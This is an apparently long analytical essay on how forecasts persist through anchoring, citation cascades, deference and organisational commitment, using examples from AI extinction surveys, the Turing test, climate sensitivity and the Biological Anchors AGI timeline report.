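| AI causes human extinction | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
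| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

With a world population of eight billion, a 2% risk of extinction means an expected 160 million deaths, and a risk of 1 in 30 million means about 270. The same people gave both answers, but a government that weighed costs against expected deaths would reach very different conclusions from them.

Anchoring may not explain the whole difference, because FRI changed both the answer format and the known odds shown beside the question. The percentage format may have pushed answers up, because people who want to say "very unlikely" tend to use whole percentages, and 1% is the smallest above zero. The very small known odds shown with the "1 in X" format may have pushed answers down. Separating the two effects would require asking for percentages beside very small known probabilities, and for "1 in X" answers beside common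 events such as the roll of a die.

FRI ran one follow-up, in which it removed the lowest of the known odds. Several people then chose the lowest number left on the list. Karger said this could mean that they were badly calibrated, or that they were just trying to say the risk was very low. In the second case, their number shows only where they rank the risk among the examples they saw.

Karger thinks even very smart people can misjudge the probabilities of unlikely events. He recalled that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and then put the chance of it causing extinction at around 15%.

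Known odds can also improve an estimate. In the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, which is closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. The anchor helped because she could reason from lightning to stings. It's much harder to reason from lightning to AI, so we can't tell from the experiment whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is closer to the truth.

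At the time of the interview, FRI had not tried the two formats on superforecasters or experts. Both groups have thought about the question more than the public has, and many of them already had a figure in mind, so the format would probably affect them less. But even a much smaller effect would matter, because if a change of format cut the specialists' 3% by a factor of ten, it would fall to 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' figure.

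The experiment is poor evidence that early estimates persist. Participants first answered about 2%, but abandoned that answer as soon as the question changed. Most of them probably had no settled belief about the risk, so the question largely determined the number. Someone who has defended a p(doom) in public for years is much more likely to have a settled belief.

### From one sitting to ten years

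Most anchoring experiments take place in a single sitting and use a stranger's number, so they show how a first number affects the next answer but not whether it still matters years later. A simple calculation suggests that one exposure would not have such a lasting effect. Suppose an anchor has left someone's date for AGI 20 years away from what the evidence supports. If 36% of the remaining error is left after each new forecast, the error falls to 7.3 years after one revision, 2.6 after two and less than one after three.

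The error would instead stay at 7.3 years if someone showed her the original number every time she reconsidered. Her own published forecast may also influence her more than a wheel of fortune influenced Tversky and Kahneman's volunteers, in which case k would be higher and the error would shrink more slowly. At a k of 0.8, a 20-year error would take ten revisions to fall to about two years.

An informed person's number is also evidence, unlike one from a wheel of fortune. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, makes this point about an experiment in which workers predicted whether students would pass a course. The experimenters told the workers that an AI system's predictions were 85% accurate and gave them practice examples that matched this figure. They then gave the workers much worse predictions and described the workers' tendency to follow them as anchoring bias.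 Collins argues that the workers behaved reasonably, given what the experimenters had told them. It is also reasonable for someone to move her AGI date towards that of a forecaster with a good record.

A forecaster may have a good reason to move towards a number she has seen, so a better test of anchoring is whether she reconsiders when that reason goes away. If she chose 2027 because she trusted Kokotajlo's median, she should have reconsidered when she learned that it had moved to 2028. If she stayed at 2027 and could give no other reason, she was probably anchored to that date.

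People can also adjust too little towards other people's numbers. The specialists and superforecasters in FRI's tournament still disagreed after months of debate, despite being offered rewards for sharing their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because nobody could check the long-range forecasts for decades.

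### What reduces the pull

The best-known remedy is to consider the opposite, by listing reasons why the first number might be wrong before giving an estimate. A forecaster who has seen 2027 as a date for AGI might write down what could delay it by ten years, and one who has seen 2060 might write down what could bring it forward by thirty. This should help most if anchoring works through selective recall, because it brings the neglected facts to mind. It could also help someone who stops adjusting too soon, by making her question the first plausible date she reaches. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* and the metastudy both found smaller effects when researchers tried to counteract anchoring, but these results do not isolate the effect of considering the opposite.

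The evidence that warning people about anchoring reduces it is mixed. Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic* lists learning about the bias as one thing that can help, but the 2022 replication cited by Röseler and colleagues found that a warning in advance made no difference. Paying people for accuracy looks no more reliable. The published studies show less anchoring on average when people have an incentive to be right, but incentives made little or no difference in the metastudy, which tested them directly.

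A forecaster can also write down an estimate before looking at anyone else's, so that other people's numbers don't influence it and there is a record of what she thought on her own. Lifland did something like this when he recorded how hard he thought longer tasks were for AI without checking what his answers implied for the date. But a forecaster's own number then becomes her starting point, and she may not move far enough from it when she sees better ones.

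Collins thinks this second mistake is more common when people work with statistical predictions. In an experiment he reanalysed, some people could change ten of a model's forecasts, and their changes made the forecasts less accurate on average. In the experiment with the AI system's predictions about students, the measures that made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Telling forecasters to distrust every number they have already seen would probably have the same problem.

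Forecasters can check their estimates of very small probabilities by answering in both of FRI's formats. Someone who first writes 2% and then 1 in 30 million learns that she does not yet have an estimate, and can review her reasoning before publishing either figure.

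## How repetition strips a guess of its caveats

The anchoring experiments show how a number affects one person's next answer. A guess can also last because other people keep repeating it, even after its author has revised it. As it spreads, writers tend to drop its caveats, other forecasters defer to it, and anyone with a very different number has to explain why.

### A forecast that became a pass mark

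In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing made one of the first numerical forecasts about AI. He imagined a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by about 2000 computers would play it so well that, after five minutes, an average judge would "not have more than 70 per cent chance" of choosing correctly. He phrased this as a prediction rather than as a threshold for intelligence, according to WordDisk's encyclopedia article *Eugene Goostman*.

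In June 2014 the University of Reading ran a contest based on the game. The university's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) said a computer would pass if judges mistook it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 10 of the 30 judges, and the university announced that a computer had passed Turing's test for the first time.

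Other writers repeated the 30% rule. *Chat Bot Passes Turing Test* (Trader, 2014) called 30% the mark "commonly cited as the passing threshold". A writer for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, credited Turing with proposing that we might describe a machine as "thinking" if it fooled 30% of the judges. Turing's guess about what computers would do by 2000 had become his definition of success, without the date.

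Thirty percent is a poor pass mark. A judge who cannot tell a computer from a person and guesses will be wrong half the time, so a computer that fools 30% of judges is still fairly easy to spot. With only 30 judges, a weak chatbot can also pass by luck. The contest had five chatbots. If each had a 25% chance of fooling any given judge, the probability that at least one would fool ten or more judges is about two in three. Earlier programs had also beaten the mark. One fooled 5 of 10 judges in 1991, and another won 59.3% of 1,334 votes in 2011.

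Critics disputed the 2014 result within days, in posts such as *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014). Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) noted the objection that the boy's age and background excused odd answers. Anticipating comparisons with earlier contests, the organisers had said that theirs put no limits on the conversation and had an independent adjudicator. Neither the objection nor the organisers' defence explains why the pass mark should be 30%. That figure probably survived because a contest needs a pass mark and Turing had not set one.

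### How a hypothesis becomes a fact

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (BMJ, 2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced the loss of hedges in research on a muscle disease, inclusion body myositis. He examined the belief that muscle fibres in patients with the disease produce β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. He collected 242 papers that discussed the belief and the 675 citations that connected them. Of those citations, 636 supported the belief, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical.

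Ten of the papers contained the main experimental evidence. Four supported the belief, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this group. One laboratory produced all four, but it also produced two of the six critical papers, so researchers seem to have neglected papers because of their results and not because of the laboratory. They stopped mentioning the critical results even though nobody had refuted them.

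Greenberg also traced a narrower claim, that β amyloid builds up before the muscle shows other damage. One paper had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it and stated without qualification that the deposits come first. Of the 37 citations for this claim, nine were to papers that did not discuss the timing.

The belief could look much better supported every year without any new experiments. If paper A cites B, and B cites C, a reader can follow a path from A to C. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, but supportive paths grew 777-fold, to about 220,000. One review article lay on 63% of the paths, and four reviews by a single research group lay on 95%. There were 28 critical paths. Anyone who checked the belief by following references would have found a lot of agreement, most of it passing through the same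 few authors.

The distortions also appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 proposals and received nine, all of them funded. Eight contained biased citations or claims that the cited papers did not support, and some applicants used these to justify their research.

He tested how much the omissions mattered by building a simulated network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the most authoritative. He did not test whether the belief was true, and he had chosen it partly because so many people accepted it. A single case cannot show how common the problem is.

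Researchers have found similar patterns in other fields. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* reports that papers finding the chemical harmful to human health were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as negative ones. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports that a paper questioning surgery to remove tumours that have spread to the lungs received only two citations in a network of 72 studies. Outright misquotation is less common. *MyCites* describes a check of 306 citations in ecology, which found that 7.2% of the cited articles gave no support to the claim. If that rate held independently at every step, a chain of ten citations would have only a 47% chance of containing no such error.

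Many of these errors may do little harm. As *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* points out, some citations are only a courtesy, and the citing paper's argument does not depend on them. Errors in citing a number can do more harm, because the later writer often uses nothing else from the source. For example, readers who saw only the year 2027 could not tell that it was a modal year and not a median. Retellings of the extinction figure from a survey of AI researchers have also dropped context.

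### Deferring to other people's numbers

Greenberg thinks many authors did not know about the contrary results because no review article mentioned them. He also suggests that the belief may have been an information cascade, in which people follow the prevailing view because it seems a better guide than their own knowledge.

Suppose forecasters take turns saying whether AGI will arrive before or after 2040. Each has one private piece of evidence with a two-in-three chance of pointing to the right answer. They hear the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. The first forecaster follows her own evidence. If the second forecaster's evidence points the other way, there is one piece on each side, and we assume he follows his own.

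If the first two forecasters both say "before", the third can infer that both had evidence for it. Even if her own evidence points to "after", it is outweighed two to one, so she should say "before". The fourth learns nothing from her answer, because she would have said "before" whatever her evidence was. He is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him, so a thousand people could agree based on two pieces of evidence.

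The first two forecasters are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two start afresh. The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is therefore

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

If 100 forecasters had shared their evidence instead, most of it would have pointed the wrong way less than one time in a thousand. Each person who joined the cascade kept useful evidence from the others, though nobody in it made a mistake.

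In theory, two people could break a false cascade by publishing contrary evidence, not just contrary answers, which would bring the next forecaster back to an even balance. Greenberg doubts that this happens reliably in biomedicine, where claims can survive contradiction. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* gives examples of unsound claims that have spread through academic publications for decades, including the "Hawthorne effect", the idea that people work harder when they know researchers are watching.

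A published date gives more information than a choice between "before" and "after". In principle, a reader could work out how much of each forecaster's date came from her own evidence and how much from other people's forecasts. Readers who don't do this will count some evidence more than once. Suppose the first forecaster's evidence points to 2030 and everyone else's points to 2050, and each newcomer publishes the simple average of the date her own evidence suggests and all the earlier published dates.

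| Forecaster | Date her own evidence supports | Date she publishes | Average of everyone's evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 2nd | 2050 | 2040 | 2040 |
| 3rd | 2050 | 2040 | 2043 |
| 4th | 2050 | 2040 | 2045 |
| 10th | 2050 | 2040 | 2048 |

The published date stays at 2040 however many people join. Each newcomer counts the first forecast directly and again through everyone who has already moved towards it, so the first guess always keeps half the weight. The ten forecasters appear to agree, although nine of them had evidence for a date ten years later.

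Real forecasters do not average so mechanically, but they do influence one another. Lifland suspects this happened with his own median. Forecasters could reduce the double counting by publishing two dates, one based on their own evidence and one that also accounts for other people's views.

### Why unusual results get more scrutiny

In the example above, few people will ask a forecaster for her reasons if she says 2040, as many others do, but she will probably have to defend an estimate of 2070. Asking for reasons is sensible, but asking only the outliers creates bias, because mistakes that bring an estimate close to the accepted figure go unnoticed.

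Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron in 1912. Physicists learned 15 years later that his result was off by 0.6%, three times its stated standard deviation, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. In the talk *Cargo Cult Science*, the physicist Richard Feynman argued that later experimenters corrected the error only gradually because they looked harder for mistakes when their results were far from Millikan's.

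In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986, reprinted 2002), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff checked how well physicists had judged their own uncertainty by comparing published measurements with later, better ones. They used a "surprise index", the share of later values that fall outside a range that should contain 98% of them. The index should be 2%. It was 7% for 306 estimates of particle properties, and it ran from 7% to 57% in seven smaller sets of measurements, with a median of 14%, according to a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias.

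This is strong evidence that physicists' error bars were too narrow, but weaker evidence that they were following each other, because instruments of similar design can share an unnoticed error. One of Henrion and Fischhoff's cases is harder to explain by shared error. Six measurements of a quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well before 1973. Later, more accurate measurements differed from the old average by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures accounted for the gap.

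The official error bars for the speed of light similarly excluded today's figure for about 25 years in the early twentieth century, according to CCSP's *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft US government review. Because the bars covered one standard deviation, they should miss the true value about a third of the time, so a single miss would mean little. A 25-year run of misses suggests that the successive values shared an error.

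Physicists have also made large corrections quickly. Between 1963 and 1969, the recommended value of one basic constant moved by more than four combined standard deviations, according to a report from NIST, the US measurement agency. Its author argued that such changes are less serious than they look. Unlike AI forecasters, experimenters can measure a constant again with better equipment.

Forecasts have missed by more than their stated uncertainty more often than physical measurements have. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, described a formula that fits past errors. It implies that about 25% of physical measurements and almost 50% of population and energy projections are off by more than two stated standard deviations, compared with about 5% if errors followed a bell curve. An AI forecaster's stated range probably deserves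 at least as much caution as an energy forecaster's.

### The climate range that lasted 40 years

Climate science offers the closest parallel to a widely shared AI date. For about four decades, the standard estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, was 1.5–4.5°C. Nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney produced that range after meeting for five days in July 1979. In the foreword to their report, the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), the chairman of the parent board called the work a "brief but intense investigation" and the report "preliminary".

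The panel put the most probable warming near 3°C, with a "probable error" of 1.5°C either way. According to RealClimate (2005), a blog by climate scientists, the range came from two models, one with a sensitivity of 2°C and the other 4°C, and Charney added half a degree of uncertainty at each end. The blog describes the range as standing on "rather shaky grounds". The panel itself warned that the models' treatment of clouds was "physically very crude", in a passage quoted by Climate Audit's *The "First" Assessed Likely Range for Climate Sensitivity* (2007).

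The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, adopted the range in its first report in 1990 and later labeled it "likely", meaning at least a 66% chance, as Sousounis (2020) recounts. A probable error marks a range with an even chance of containing the true value. If Charney's panel used the term strictly, confidence in the same range had risen from 50% to at least 66%. More research could justify that increase, but someone who saw only "1.5–4.5°C" could not tell that the confidence had changed.

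Van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and colleagues (1998) called the range an "anchoring device" because, in their account, it held together groups with different needs, such as modellers and policymakers, who could all use the same figure while understanding it somewhat differently. This is different from the pull of a number on one person's judgement. The range lasted because it was imprecise enough for scientists to absorb new findings by reinterpreting it and leaving its ends alone, much as Kokotajlo's 2027 stayed in place while the event it referred to changed.

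The IPCC also had a reason to keep an agreed figure. Hulme notes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that people see the IPCC's authority as resting on its ability to communicate a scientific consensus. Van der Sluijs (2010) later argued that this consensus approach gives dissent too little exposure.

The rival explanation is that the evidence did not justify a change. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C on its own. That warming adds water vapour to the air and alters clouds, which produces a further fraction *f* of the warming, which produces more in turn. The total is

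1.2 + 1.2*f* + 1.2*f*² + … = 1.2 / (1 − *f*) °C,

the same kind of sum as in the model of accelerating AI progress. An *f* of 0.6 gives 3°C, 0.7 gives 4°C and 0.8 gives 6°C. Scientists who could not tell 0.6 from 0.8 could not rule out very high values.

Individual studies therefore gave the assessors little reason to change the range. Skeptical Science's *A detailed look at climate sensitivity* quotes a 2002 study whose median was 6.1°C, well above the range, but whose most likely value was 2.1°C. Another study on the same page gave 1.0–4.1°C. The IPCC raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, then returned it to 1.5°C in 2013. If the panel had been slowly catching up with old evidence, it would have kept moving the range in one direction.

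In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4.0°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. It combined evidence from the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century, and climates in the distant past. The new range is half as wide as Charney's but has almost the same centre. If scientists had been anchored to a wrong value since 1979, better evidence should have moved the centre. The central estimate therefore seems to have persisted because the evidence kept supporting it.

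The case for the width of the range is weaker. By 2008, leading climate models already ranged from 2.6°C to 4.1°C, according to a review quoted by Skeptical Science. That is very close to the range the IPCC adopted 13 years later. But the models' spread does not capture all the uncertainty, and modellers knew the accepted range when they built and adjusted their models. The IPCC may have been too slow to narrow the range, or it may have been right to wait for evidence that did not depend on the models. AI forecasters have less independent evidence to wait for, because many of them study the same benchmark trends and read each other's forecasts.

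James Hansen, whose model supplied the 4°C figure in 1979, disputes the 2021 range. In a 2023 paper whose abstract appears in *Climate Sensitivity*, he estimated that sensitivity is 4.8°C, give or take 1.2°C, based on how much temperatures changed between ice ages and warm periods. If he is right, the central estimate has been too low since 1979, and the agreement around 3°C made the error harder to see.

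## How an organisation commits itself to an estimate

An organisation that acts on an estimate gives its staff reasons to keep it. They may have spent a year writing the report behind it, or made grants that would look misjudged if it were wrong. Psychologists study a similar problem called escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in.

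### Staw's experiment and the attempts to repeat it

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to imagine running a struggling company with two divisions, one for consumer products and one for industrial products. Some students chose which division would get $10 million of development money, while others read that someone else had made that choice. Staw then showed the students five years of invented results, good or bad, and asked them to split another $20 million between the divisions.

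*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that, among the 119 students who had made the first choice themselves, those whose division had done badly gave it 64.8% of the new money, while those whose division had done well gave it 46.0%. On a budget of $20 million, the difference was $3.8 million. The gap was smaller among students who had not made the first choice, which suggested that people were trying to justify their own decisions.

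It is less clear that the students made a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students had too little information to tell which division would earn more from the new money. They could have defended investing in either. Development work can take years to pay off, so a division that had done badly for five years might still have been a good investment.

Armstrong and colleagues got the original materials from Staw and changed the decision to one about advertising, and later to one about product design. Their seven comparisons involved 365 people, all of whom had made the first choice.

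| Decision | Share reinvested after bad results | Share reinvested after good results |
|---|---|---|
| Staw: development spending | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, five years of results (MBA students) | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, five years of results | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, five quarters of results | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, five years of results (New Zealand) | 49.8% | 50.4% |
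| Advertising, five quarters of results (New Zealand) | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Product design, five years of results | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, five quarters of results | 47.5% | 56.3% |
| Average of the seven new comparisons | 54.1% | 55.2% |

Five of the seven went in the opposite direction from Staw's result. The two that agreed with it were not statistically significant, and in both the students had seen only five quarters of results. People may reasonably stand by a choice when they think it is too early to judge, although the product-design students who saw quarterly results did the reverse.

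Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used a Polish translation of Staw's original case and analysed answers from 365 people. Participants gave more money to the division that had done well, whether or not they had made the first choice. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Unlike Staw, it did not ask participants who made the first choice to write a short justification of it, and writing down reasons might be what commits people. Anyone who publishes a forecast with a supporting report has also written down their reasons. But Armstrong and colleagues kept that step and still found little escalation.

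Other attempts to replicate Staw's study had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the original investment. FORRT's database entry on Staw's study, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists the failed Polish replication and one mixed result.

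The published research as a whole looks more favourable. A 2012 meta-analysis of more than 160 studies by Sleesman and colleagues found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money and time. *The psychology of project termination*, a paper for project managers, cites the same work for the most closely studied causes, which are sunk costs (money or effort that nobody can get back), the wish to justify an earlier decision, and the wish to finish a project. A cause can be heavily studied without being well supported, and journals' preference for positive results may have inflated these findings, as it did with anchoring. The evidence for sunk costs looks stronger than the evidence for Staw's idea that personal responsibility makes people escalate.

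Escalation may also fade. Armstrong and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people escalated after the first bad news but stopped as more arrived. If that is typical, escalation could delay a revision by a round or two, but it could keep an estimate unchanged for ten years only if bad news were rare or easy to explain away, as it often is with long-range forecasts.

### From spending decisions to forecasts

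The study closest to forecasting is by the economists John Beshears and Katherine Milkman (2011), who examined stock analysts' predictions of company earnings. Some analysts had published a quarterly forecast far from the consensus, and the company's results then contradicted it. These analysts revised their full-year forecasts less towards the new evidence than analysts who had stayed near the consensus. In the simple model of a slow forecaster, they put more weight *k* on their old figure.

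Standing firm made these analysts' forecasts less accurate on average, which suggests that they were not acting on better information than others had. Beshears and Milkman also found no sign that analysts had a financial incentive to stand by extreme views. Stubborn people may still be more likely to publish unusual forecasts in the first place, in which case the public commitment would be a result of their stubbornness rather than its cause.

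An analyst finds out every quarter whether she was right, but someone who forecast AGI for 2050 gets only indirect evidence, such as benchmark scores. The forecaster can usually argue that this evidence bears on something else, which makes it easier to stick to the estimate than it was for the analysts.

Both the analysts and Staw's students made their decisions alone. In an organisation, several people share a decision, and some of their careers depend on it. A manager who wants to keep a bad decision off his record may go on backing a failing project, which can be rational for him though irrational for the firm. Mark Keil, an information systems researcher, and his colleagues have found this kind of escalation in a substantial minority of software projects, which managers kept funding after clear signs of trouble.

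Replacing the people responsible might not remove the commitment. In one experiment that Białek and colleagues cite, people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into it. A programme officer who inherits a strategy built around 2050 could feel a similar duty towards her predecessor's work. Białek and colleagues rejected inherited commitment as the reason responsibility made no difference in their own experiment, because their participants favoured the successful division.

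They also cite a study of doctors who would continue an unsuccessful treatment for one patient but would not start it for another with identical symptoms. Organisations could similarly ask whether they would choose 2050 today if nobody there had ever published a date.

Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross recommended that organisations give later decisions to someone other than the person who made the first one. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this advice inside a working organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* and found conditional support for it. Staw and Ross also recommended reducing the risk that the project would fail, but the study found no support for this.

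### How Biological Anchors reached a date near 2050

The most publicly discussed AI case is that of Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving that has funded a large share of AI safety research. Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, wrote the 2020 report on biological anchors. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls it the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s.

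Cotra compared the computation that developers could use to train an AI system with the computation that training an AGI would take. OpenAI had used about 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOPs) to train GPT-3, the most advanced model in 2020.

Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation an AGI would need. Several of her guesses started from the computing power of a human brain, and differed in whether the AI would have to learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years. Her highest guess, about 10⁴⁵ FLOPs, covered all the calculations that animal brains had performed in evolutionary history. For this guess, she could ignore every animal except nematodes, which are tiny worms, because they are so numerous. She then took a weighted average of her guesses.

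On the supply side, she projected how much developers would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. She also allowed for algorithmic progress, or better methods that achieve the same result with less computation. If developers use twice as many FLOPs and their methods are 1.3 times as efficient, their effective computing power grows 2.6-fold.

A simplified version shows which of these inputs matter most. If AGI needs 10^*m* times as much effective computing power as GPT-3 had, and the available amount grows *g*-fold every year, the wait is

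*m* / log₁₀ *g* years.

Alexander puts the distance to cross at about twelve orders of magnitude, so *m* is 12, and says Cotra expected 3.6-fold yearly growth. The wait is then 12 / 0.556, or about 22 years. Cotra's own median was later, around 2050, because her model was more complicated. In the simplified version, a tenfold mistake about what AGI requires moves the date by only 1.8 years, while a mistake about *g* affects every year of the wait.

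The large error was in an input that looked ordinary, but many critics concentrated on the odd-looking anchors. Those anchors mattered little because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. According to Alexander, keeping only the human-brain anchor with a planning horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimate.

### The input with the least work behind it

Cotra wrote that, of the four main components of her model, algorithmic progress was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about". Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

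A halving time of *h* months means a yearly efficiency gain of 2^(12/*h*) − 1, so the figures she had can be compared with the one she used and with later measurements by the research group Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Months to halve the computation needed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Software for standard optimisation problems, 1996–2017 | 13 | 90% |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 | 68% |
| Six fields in a 2013 review, as a colleague summarised it for Cotra | 13 to 36 | 26% to 90% |
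| Cotra's forecast | about 32 | about 30% |
| Epoch AI's later measurement for leading AI models | about 8 | about 200% |

Cotra said she had used the earlier halving times as "anchoring points" and then adjusted towards slower progress, because the earlier studies covered narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. Large groups of researchers could work on those tasks directly, which nobody could yet do for a system as general as AGI. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She added that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

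They would have been right, but adjusting the other way would not have been enough, because Cotra's starting point misled her more than her adjustment did. Even the fastest trend available to her, 90% a year, was less than half the rate Epoch AI later measured. Researchers have since found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task for which people had already found most of the big improvements, while the frontier of AI still had plenty of room for improvement.

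Alexander reports that effective computing power actually grew 10.7-fold a year, from about 3.6-fold growth in raw computation and 3-fold growth in efficiency. He also gives 3.6 as the growth in *effective* computing power that the forecasters had expected. If both figures are right, they must have expected raw computation to grow about 2.8-fold a year, since 2.8 × 1.3 is about 3.6. Correcting each input in the simplified formula gives:

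| Inputs corrected | Effective growth per year | Wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6-fold | 22 years |
| Raw computation only | 4.7-fold | 18 years |
| Algorithmic progress only | 8.3-fold | 13 years |
| Both | 10.7-fold | 12 years |

Most of the error therefore came from the figure Cotra had trusted least. Her warning was accurate, but a reader who knew only "2050" would not have seen it. The date got its reputation from the whole report, including the parts she had researched carefully.

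The best-known corrected date comes from a successor model that Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published in 2023. It allowed for AI speeding up AI research, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. On these numbers, leaving out AI's effect on AI research accounts for ten years of the change and the wrong growth rates for another 13.

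Alexander says 2030 "matches the current vibes", but this is weak support for the date, since a corrected model that gave 2060 would have been received less favourably. The corrected model still depends on guesses about how much computation AGI needs. Its date may also be too late, as Lifland and his co-authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Cotra was too confident in 2020, but she was not clinging to an old figure. Her sources contained no trend in algorithmic progress as fast as 200% a year, and much of the data behind that measurement came later. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI by the dates that now serve as medians. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that she had used fixed values for important inputs instead of ranges. If she had allowed algorithmic progress to range from 30% to 200% a year, that input alone would have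 varied the wait in the simplified formula from 13 to 22 years.

Her later behaviour does not look like escalation. She was personally responsible for the estimate and had defended it in a long public report. AI then improved faster than the estimate implied, and by 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, about ten years earlier than it had been two years before. It may have helped that she had already named the part most likely to be wrong, so she could revise it without rejecting the rest.

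### Yudkowsky's charge

An organisation can keep acting on an estimate after the forecaster who made it has changed her mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks something like this happened at Open Philanthropy, where the research group he founded, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had sought funding. In December 2025 he made this charge in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* and asked people with inside knowledge to refute it.

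In his account, Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, had settled on a median estimate that AGI was about 30 years away and on a low risk of catastrophe. He cites Cotra's report and Joe Carlsmith's, which put the risk at about 5%. He says that funding was decided on the basis of these beliefs and that their holders promoted them at the expense of sounder ones. As he remembers it, leaders who disagreed with the 30-year median generally expected AGI even later. He also recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI should expect decisions about its funding to rest on roughly those premises.

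Yudkowsky said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had decided where substantial sums went, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count internal debate or forum posts by mid-level employees. He also dismissed statements that conceded a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, comparing them to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who tells the passengers there is a 10% chance of it going down within a week.

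This is a reasonable way to look for an institutional anchor, because an organisation can tolerate dissent without ever acting on it. But it is unfair in that Yudkowsky counts only dissent in the direction he regards as correct, and he is judging with knowledge that nobody had in 2020. A funder that gave equal weight to people who expected AGI in 2035 and people who expected it in 2080 might have been doing its job well at the time.

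### The replies

A researcher who had worked at an academic centre funded by Open Philanthropy, and had non-public knowledge of the foundation, accepted much of the description. He wrote that a 30-year median and a 10% risk of ruin would be about right if you had to ascribe one view to the organisation around 2020, though this left out a great deal of detail. He disputed that the foundation had set out to promote the view, and did not think the view had much effect on grants for technical research.

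His reason was that people almost always want to act on the possibility that AGI will come soon, because that is the case they can most easily influence. Suppose that a research grant does ten times as much good if AGI arrives by 2036 as it does if AGI arrives later, when many more people could do the same work. A funder who gives early arrival a 10% chance would value the grant at

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 units,

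with more than half of that coming from the early case. At a 50% chance, the value would be 5.5 units, with about nine-tenths coming from the early case. Both funders would mostly look for projects that help if AGI comes soon, so they might well choose the same ones. But the grant is worth almost three times as much to the funder at 50%, who should therefore be willing to spend more and to spend it sooner. The argument is a good answer to the claim that a long median distorted *which* technical projects received money. It does much less to show that the median had no influence on *how much* the foundation spent.

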